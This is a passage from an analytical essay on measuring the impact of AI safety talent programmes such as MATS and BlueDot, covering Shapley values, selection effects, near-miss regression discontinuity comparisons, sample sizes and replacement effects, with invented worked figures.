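channel's Shapley value = ½ × [(channel only − neither) + (both − course only)]

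Suppose that of 100 people like Tomas, 10 would get safety jobs with neither the channel nor the course, 20 with only the channel, 40 with only the course, and 80 with both. If the channel comes first, it adds 10 jobs and the course then adds 60. If the course comes first, it adds 30 and the channel then adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, the channel adds 25 jobs and the course adds 45, which sum to the 70 jobs that the two produced together.

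Their counterfactual impacts don't add up in this way. Without the channel, 40 of the 80 people would not have got their jobs, and without the course, 60 would not have. Each organisation can correctly report its own figure, but the two sum to 100 because many people needed both the channel and the course.

The sum can also be too small. Here is the same calculation for a channel and a course that can largely replace each other:

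| Invented figures, for 100 people | Many people need both | Either is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with neither | 10 | 10 |
| Jobs with only the channel | 20 | 75 |
| Jobs with only the course | 40 | 75 |
| Jobs with both | 80 | 80 |
| Jobs lost by cutting only the channel | 40 | 5 |
| Jobs lost by cutting only the course | 60 | 5 |
| Jobs lost by cutting both | 70 | 70 |
| Shapley value of the channel | 25 | 35 |
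| Shapley value of the course | 45 | 35 |

A funder who adds up the reports of separate organisations will get the wrong total, whether people need both the channel and the course or either would be enough. Suppose the channel costs $400,000 and the course $1.2 million. If many people need both, adding the two claims gives 100 jobs at $16,000 each, but the real figure is 70 jobs at about $23,000 each. If either is usually enough, the reports will credit each with only five jobs, and the funder might cut both on that basis and lose 70 jobs.

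Shapley values add up to the total impact, so they suit a funder who wants to describe what a whole set of grants achieved. They are a poor guide to whether to cut a single grant. Where many people need both sources, the channel's Shapley value is 25, but cutting the channel loses 40 jobs. Where either source is enough, the value is 35, but cutting the channel loses five. A funder considering one programme, with the others staying as they are, needs to know that programme's counterfactual impact.

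Tomas's four sources can be arranged in 24 orders and form 16 combinations, from none to all four. Calculating the Shapley values requires his chance of getting a job under every combination, but he has experienced only one. If he needed all four sources, each gets a quarter of the credit. If any one would have been enough, each also gets a quarter, even though removing one would then have made no difference.

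Careers often seem to include several things the person couldn't have done without. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited personal grants that removed his worries about money, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him, and the philanthropic funding that let Apollo start. A stranger had handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, eight years before he joined MATS.

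An organisation can instead claim a fraction of each career. 80,000 Hours writes that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached now have full-time AI safety roles. It reasons that if the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This estimate depends directly on the 10%, which is an assumption. In a study of its 2022 course, BlueDot judged that the course had redirected 20 of the 123 people later working in the field, or 16%, which suggests a slightly higher figure.

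## Estimating what would have happened without the programme

A programme's alumni figures can look good because of selection effects, even if the programme changed nobody's career. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ERA, Talos and LASR Labs, and looked for estimates of what similar people did without the programme. By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

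| What she looked for | Programmes that had published it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The audit covers only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. The funder may therefore know more than the public does, but outsiders cannot check whether those investigations had a comparison group.

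Thomas-Walters also noticed that the richest programmes shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd thought this was because the camp had struggled to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to pay for an assessment. If he is right, funders could change this by asking programmes for outside assessments. Outside AI safety, one of Coefficient Giving's 2026 careers grants already supports an effort to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries.

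### Why alumni answers are not enough

Thomas-Walters thought the most significant finding in MATS's 2024 alumni survey may have been that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found another way into the field, so MATS may be presenting the results of its selection process as effects of the programme.

The 30% suggests this but doesn't establish it, because someone who saw MATS as her only route into the field might also have been willing to work for nothing. MATS gathered more direct evidence by asking the 63 fellows of its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead. Respondents could choose several answers, and 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside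 alignment. Depending on how much the first two groups overlap, between 24% and 37% expected that they might have been doing alignment research anyway. These answers cover only one winter, so they are weak evidence of where the fellows would have been two years later.

An outside evaluator can do somewhat better by tracing participants' careers instead of surveying them. For its assessment of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research traced 101 participants from three camps, picked out those who did more safety research afterwards, and judged whether each would have succeeded without the camp. This avoids survey non-response, but the last step is still a judgement about each person. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so even those who became much more involved afterwards may not have needed it. The field was also growing, so some of them would have become more involved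 anyway.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed using records that programmes already hold:

1. Choose the outcome in advance. She suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Take the application scores from a past round and find the cutoff.
3. List the applicants just above it and the near misses just below it.
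4. Look up what each of them was doing after 18 months, using LinkedIn, personal websites and conference proceedings.
5. Compare the two groups, allowing for the difference in their scores.

The allowance in the last step is what makes this a *regression discontinuity design*. An analyst plots the outcome against the score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff:

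effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

Suppose 60% of the people who scored up to ten points above the cutoff work in the field, compared with 45% of those who scored up to ten points below it, and the average person in the upper group scored ten points more. If the chance of entering the field rises by one percentage point with each point of score, the difference in scores accounts for ten of the 15 percentage points, and the programme added the other five.

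The method works if nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. Thomas-Walters argued that admission scores are close to random within a few points of it. She cited one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which the forum user LawrenceC had collected. The differences between the researcher's initial and later ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the two people who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". One researcher's memory of earlier impressions is weak evidence about any programme's scoring. The bigger risk is that staff raise a borderline score to admit somebody they like, or set the cutoff at a natural break in quality after seeing the scores. In either case, the people on the two sides of the cutoff would differ before the programme began.

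### What narrow winners of Dutch grants gained

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this method to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs research grants of €250,000. Reviewers score the proposals, and every applicant who scores above a cutoff gets a grant. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

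| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had raised about €180,000 more than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Other neighbouring ranks, such as the first two and the next two above the line, showed no significant difference in later funding. This supports the idea that the gap resulted from winning the first grant and not from the winners being better applicants.

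Publications and citations, by contrast, didn't jump at the cutoff, so an evaluation that only counted papers would have missed the grant's large effect on careers. A fellowship could likewise help people get jobs without making them better researchers, which is a reason to record both outcomes, as Thomas-Walters suggests.

Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant. Among those who applied, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. On this rough calculation, lower application rates explain about five of the 16 percentage points. A near-miss comparison measures the effect of acceptance against rejection, and rejection may itself discourage people. If MATS didn't exist, nobody would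 be rejected from it, so the comparison could exaggerate what MATS adds.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a later replication covering 14 funding programmes and almost 110,000 applications in Europe and North America, shows how much selection can contribute. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflected existing differences between winners and other applicants, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining 2 points. This effect is also much smaller than the Dutch one, so a fellowship shouldn't assume that its own effect will resemble either.

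The replication also tested an earlier finding that rejected applicants who reapplied later had a higher citation impact than those who had won. This difference probably arose because rejected researchers were more likely to reapply if they were already doing well. Comparing MATS fellows only with rejected applicants who are still visible in AI safety would introduce the same bias, so the follow-up needs to include people who went back to ordinary software jobs.

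### Finding the cutoff at MATS

Mentors make the final choice at MATS, so comparing applicants just above and just below the application score cutoff is a poor way to measure the fellowship's effect. Suppose 5% of those just above the cutoff become fellows and none of those just below do. If the fellowship raises each fellow's chance of a safety job by 15 percentage points, the share of everyone just above the cutoff who get safety jobs rises by only 0.75 points.

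The mentors' rankings would work better. An analyst could use them to compare the last people each research group took with the first it left out, as in the Dutch study. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist would be a natural comparison group, excluding any who later received places.

Applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff often apply again. If 90% of the people just above the cutoff take part and 30% of those just below it get in a year later, the two groups' participation rates differ by only 60 percentage points. The analyst should keep everyone in their original group and divide the gap in outcomes by 0.6, so a gap of nine points would imply an effect of 15 points per participant. Moving successful reapplicants into the accepted group would remove the most persistent people from the rejected group.

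Other near misses will join a different fellowship, and no calculation can correct for this. The comparison then measures what MATS adds when applicants could join ERA or LASR Labs instead. That could be close to nothing even if the programmes together add a lot, as in the invented example of the channel and course that could largely replace each other.

### How many applicants the comparison needs

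To detect a difference between two rates, an analyst needs roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two rates, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 60% of accepted applicants and 45% of near misses are in the field, each group needs 170 people.

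A discontinuity design needs more people than a comparison of two averages, because the analyst has to estimate where two sloping lines meet the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs four times as many people, or 680 per group. Thomas-Walters used a figure of 60 fellows for MATS, but 108 people accepted offers in summer 2026. ARENA, a bootcamp in machine-learning skills for safety research, takes about 30.

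| Programme | Fellows per cohort | Smallest gap one cohort could reliably detect | Cohorts needed for a simple comparison | Cohorts needed for a discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 108 | 19 points | 2 | 7 |
| ARENA | 30 | 36 points | 6 | 23 |
| LASR Labs | 12 to 16 | 49 to 56 points | 11 to 15 | 43 to 57 |

These numbers are optimistic because they include every fellow, even those far above the cutoff. If only a third of MATS fellows are close enough to the cutoff to include, the simple comparison needs five cohorts instead of two. MATS could partly offset the smaller sample by following up more near misses, since it has far more rejected applicants than fellows. With three near misses for each fellow, 113 fellows would be enough. But applicants further below the cutoff are less comparable to the fellows.

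The calculation also assumes a large effect. Detecting a five-point gap (60% against 55%) would take about 1,500 people per group, so a small study that finds no difference doesn't show that a programme fails. With 60 people per group and no observed gap, the true effect could still be between −18 and +18 points. One commenter on the audit feared that a funder would read such a result as a failure. Publishing the range with the result would help prevent this.

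### Pooling the records

Because cohorts are small, Thomas-Walters suggested pooling data from several programmes. There should be enough people for this. In an April 2026 review of hiring needs, Weronika Żurek, who works on building the AI safety field, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes that year. A tenth of them would be enough for a simple comparison if programmes could match them with as many near misses. The result would be an average across programmes, so it wouldn't show whether any particular one works.

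A score of 80 doesn't mean the same thing at every programme, so an analyst pooling data across programmes would have to use each person's distance from their programme's cutoff. The meaning of a score can also vary within a programme. A commenter who had managed technical hiring described a round that failed because the panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, and this didn't show in the final scores. Staff can check for this by comparing the scores two people give the same application. Pooling also requires matching names across programmes, because someone who narrowly missed a place at one may have been a fellow at another.

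Applicants gave their details to apply, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters wrote that a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in using the data. Analysts should work with pseudonyms and not report on individuals. For future rounds, she recommended adding a consent checkbox to the application form. For past rounds, fresh consent is probably the weaker option because some applicants wouldn't reply, as happened with the alumni surveys.

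A commenter with experience in global health also warned that a programme could run the whole analysis privately, then release its data only if the results were flattering. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the data. She also recommended having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who had taken part. This is hard with LinkedIn profiles because fellows list their fellowships there, so a second person would need to remove those entries first.

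None of this has to cost much. The same commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Paying 340 applicants, half accepted and half rejected, would cost $17,000, a little more than one MATS fellow's twelve-week stipend.

### Two earlier attempts

The nearest example Thomas-Walters could find in effective altruism was a study by James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024). They were on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference for people interested in the movement. They surveyed attendees before the event and six months later, and put the same questions to people on a mailing list who hadn't attended. They estimated the conference's effect as the change among attendees minus the change among non-attendees, a method called *difference in differences*.

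Seventy-eight people completed both surveys. On 19 of the 20 numerical measures, including attending events, volunteering and applying for jobs, the changes in the two groups didn't differ significantly. The exception was donations, where attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, so the conference appeared to have raised donations by A$1,306 per person. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't attribute this to the conference, because some people in the comparison group gave once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year in June, and the second survey could have missed those donations as it asked only about the previous six months.

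The groups also differed from the start. Attendees had about 13 friends in the movement, compared with about five for non-attendees, and had applied for far more jobs and grants. Subtracting the earlier answers removes constant differences, but a student and a settled professional might have changed at different rates anyway. The study was also small. In the comments, a researcher calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the apparent size and would have needed about 200 people per group. A member of the team that runs the conferences said much of their value probably came from a few cases, which such a survey would miss.

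Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended that a larger conference take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. That would make the two groups comparable, but a comparison with only 30 people in each could reliably detect only a very large effect.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving the lives of animals, has run two randomised trials that are closer to what AI safety programmes would need. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes both trials, which were registered in advance. For a nine-week online course, staff invited 161 of 321 applicants at random and sent the rest an apology, so the trial was almost large enough to detect a difference of 15 points. For one-to-one careers calls, they invited 68 of 134.

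Six months later, invited applicants had changed their careers and plans in more promising ways on several measures, although their attitudes had hardly changed. But more people had dropped out of the control group than the invited group, so randomisation no longer ensured that the people who answered in each group were comparable. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, the effects were similar in size but none was statistically significant. Staff also compared everyone's jobs on LinkedIn seven to 13 months after they applied, a comparison that didn't depend on who answered a survey. Those results looked promising too, but it was too early for most people to have changed jobs.

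The trials show that a careers organisation can randomise its applicants, but that the results may still be unclear. Randomising also meant turning away half the people who wanted help, and Animal Advocacy Careers wrote that it would not use a control group if it offered the service again.

### Speed, exceptional people and screening

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that whether they would have got there eventually matters less. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes a near-miss study easier, because the time until someone's first safety job is simple to observe. But one follow-up isn't enough. Suppose 60% of fellows and 45% of near misses are in the field after 18 months, but 70% of both groups are after three years. The programme has then got people into the field sooner without increasing the number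 who entered it. If the gap averaged ten percentage points over the three years, the gain was 0.3 years of work per fellow, or a bit under four months.

Another commenter proposed that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who will work only with the people they choose, and that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. He also thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, so a weaker cohort could do lasting harm. These are strong reasons not to randomise the whole intake, but weaker reasons not to hold a lottery for the last 20 places among 40 borderline candidates, if mentors agreed to it. That lottery would take nine cohorts to reach 170 people per group. Kidd's objections don't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal to study past rounds because, as she pointed out, it doesn't require any mentor to take a different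 fellow.

Kidd also doubted that outside evaluators would know enough about AI safety to judge a programme's impact, since researchers disagree about whether some well-known safety techniques help or harm. This does make the value of the work hard to judge, but checking whether someone has a full-time job in the field takes much less expertise.

Someone who runs ML4Good's selection objected that the three best participants in a cohort of 15 may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a study of people near the cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the cutoff. She conceded that a funder could use her design to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

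Her reply depends on how much the value of people's careers varies. Suppose a borderline fellow's career is worth 1 unit and the programme raises her chance of having it by 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.15. An exceptional fellow's career is worth 20 units, and the programme raises his chance from 95% to 97%. That gain is 0.4, more than twice as much. A measure that counts jobs would record the founder of a new research organisation as one person employed. Interviews with the few most successful alumni, like those 80,000 Hours conducts, may be the only practical evidence about such people.

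Other commenters argued that a fellowship saves employers time, because a place on a competitive programme shows that somebody has already vetted the candidate. Thomas-Walters agreed that this has value even if the programme changes nobody's career, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. This benefit comes from selecting people well, so a near-miss study would wrongly count part of it as an effect of the training.

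At least one respondent to the MATS alumni survey wrote that the programme had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. This is a counterexample for one person who replied, who rejected the whole exercise because they thought the programmes obviously work and certainly aren't hurting anyone. A comparison group would show whether such setbacks are rare.

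### Whether someone else would have done the job

Even a perfect estimate of what a programme did for its participants leaves out replacement. Thomas-Walters's test of whether a hire adds to the field has two conditions, whose probabilities can be multiplied if they are independent:

added workers per hire = chance the person would not have entered × chance the job would not have been filled as well

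Suppose a programme reports 100 hires. Forty per cent of the people wouldn't have entered the field without it, and 25% of the jobs would have stayed empty or gone to somebody clearly worse. If these two conditions are unrelated, the programme added about 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 workers. The number could be as high as 25 if the people who wouldn't have entered are mostly the ones with rare skills, or as low as zero if they mostly took jobs that many others could do.

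A near-miss study can't detect replacement and may count it as a benefit. Suppose one fellow and one near miss compete for the same job, and each would have a 50% chance without the fellowship. With it, the fellow's chance rises to 60% and the near miss's falls to 40%. The study would find a gap of 20 percentage points, twice the fellow's real gain, although one person gets the job either way. The Dutch comparison of professorships has the same problem, because a narrow winner may get a chair that would otherwise have gone to a narrow loser.

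The programme's effect also depends on what the runner-up does next. If she takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field has still grown by one person. Alumni who start organisations create jobs rather than fill existing ones, though the funders of those jobs may have had to turn down somebody else.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) tried to combine these considerations in a single unit, which is roughly the impact of adding one top candidate who would not otherwise have existed and who takes an average job at an effective animal charity. It estimated that its course had produced five units through the people it knew had found relevant paid jobs, based partly on interviews with them. This estimate is more informative than a count of jobs, but the people interviewed seldom know who would have been hired in their place.

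Employers know who else they could have hired. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. She found only 80,000 Hours doing anything similar, in its headhunting service. Managers could also estimate how long the job would have stayed open and how much better the new person is than the runner-up. If a hire fills a vacancy three months sooner and does 10% more work than the runner-up would have done over the next two years, the gain is 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 months of work, compared with the 24 months a simple count would give.

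### Which jobs are hard to fill

Replacement is probably most common among junior researchers. Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that the supply of young technical researchers is strong. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce. MATS reached a similar conclusion in late 2025 from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that organisations can't take on more junior people because they lack seniors to mentor them, and that AI automation is raising the standard newcomers have to meet. The two findings aren't independent, because Żurek relies partly on those interviews.

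Her review also describes shortages in other roles. Organisations struggle to hire heads of operations and people who can run programmes, and only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. She had less evidence about policy jobs, for which the most detailed public source was three years old.

The same programme size can therefore mean very different things, as these invented figures show:

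| For 100 hires | Junior researchers | Senior operations staff |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have entered otherwise | 40% | 40% |
| Job would not have been filled as well | 10% | 60% |
| Workers added | 4 | 24 |

A job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill. Żurek had heard of operations vacancies that drew hundreds of applications, almost none of them good enough. Many fellowships also leave places empty despite rejecting nearly everyone, so either suitable people are rarer than the application numbers suggest or the selection process misses them. Thomas-Walters hadn't seen a public test of whether the field lacks people or the capacity to employ them. She proposed recording how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and managers' explanations for failed searches.

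Scarcity also changes over time. A junior researcher who displaces an equally good one today adds little, but one who would otherwise have left the field may become a mentor in five years, long after an 18-month follow-up has ended.

### Media have no cutoff

Anyone can watch a video, so there is no group of narrowly rejected viewers to compare with those who watched it. BlueDot could estimate its course's effect on people who come from a particular channel by comparing the applicants from that channel it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Both groups would have watched the video, so the comparison couldn't measure the video's effect. Even this comparison would need many applicants. At the March 2024 acceptance rate of 15% for applicants from Rational Animations, BlueDot would need more than 1,100 applications from the channel to accept 170 people.

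A funder who applies the course's result to a video could seriously underestimate the video's effect. Suppose the video brings in 100 people who would not otherwise have applied. The course accepts 15 of them, and nine of those (60%) later work in AI safety. A near-miss study finds that 45% would have done so without a place, so the course accounts for about two of the nine jobs. The other seven people would have entered the field without the course, but perhaps not without the video. Some of the 85 rejected viewers may also have entered the field by other routes, and any who wouldn't have done so without the video should count towards its effect.

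If near-miss studies found that courses and fellowships add little because determined applicants enter the field anyway, the next question would be why those applicants were so determined. A video might have contributed, or they might have found the subject without it. Randomly inviting people to watch the video would help to distinguish these possibilities.

If BlueDot scores applications for its media grants, it could compare creators just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. That would show whether the grants led to more videos or larger audiences, but not how many viewers changed careers.
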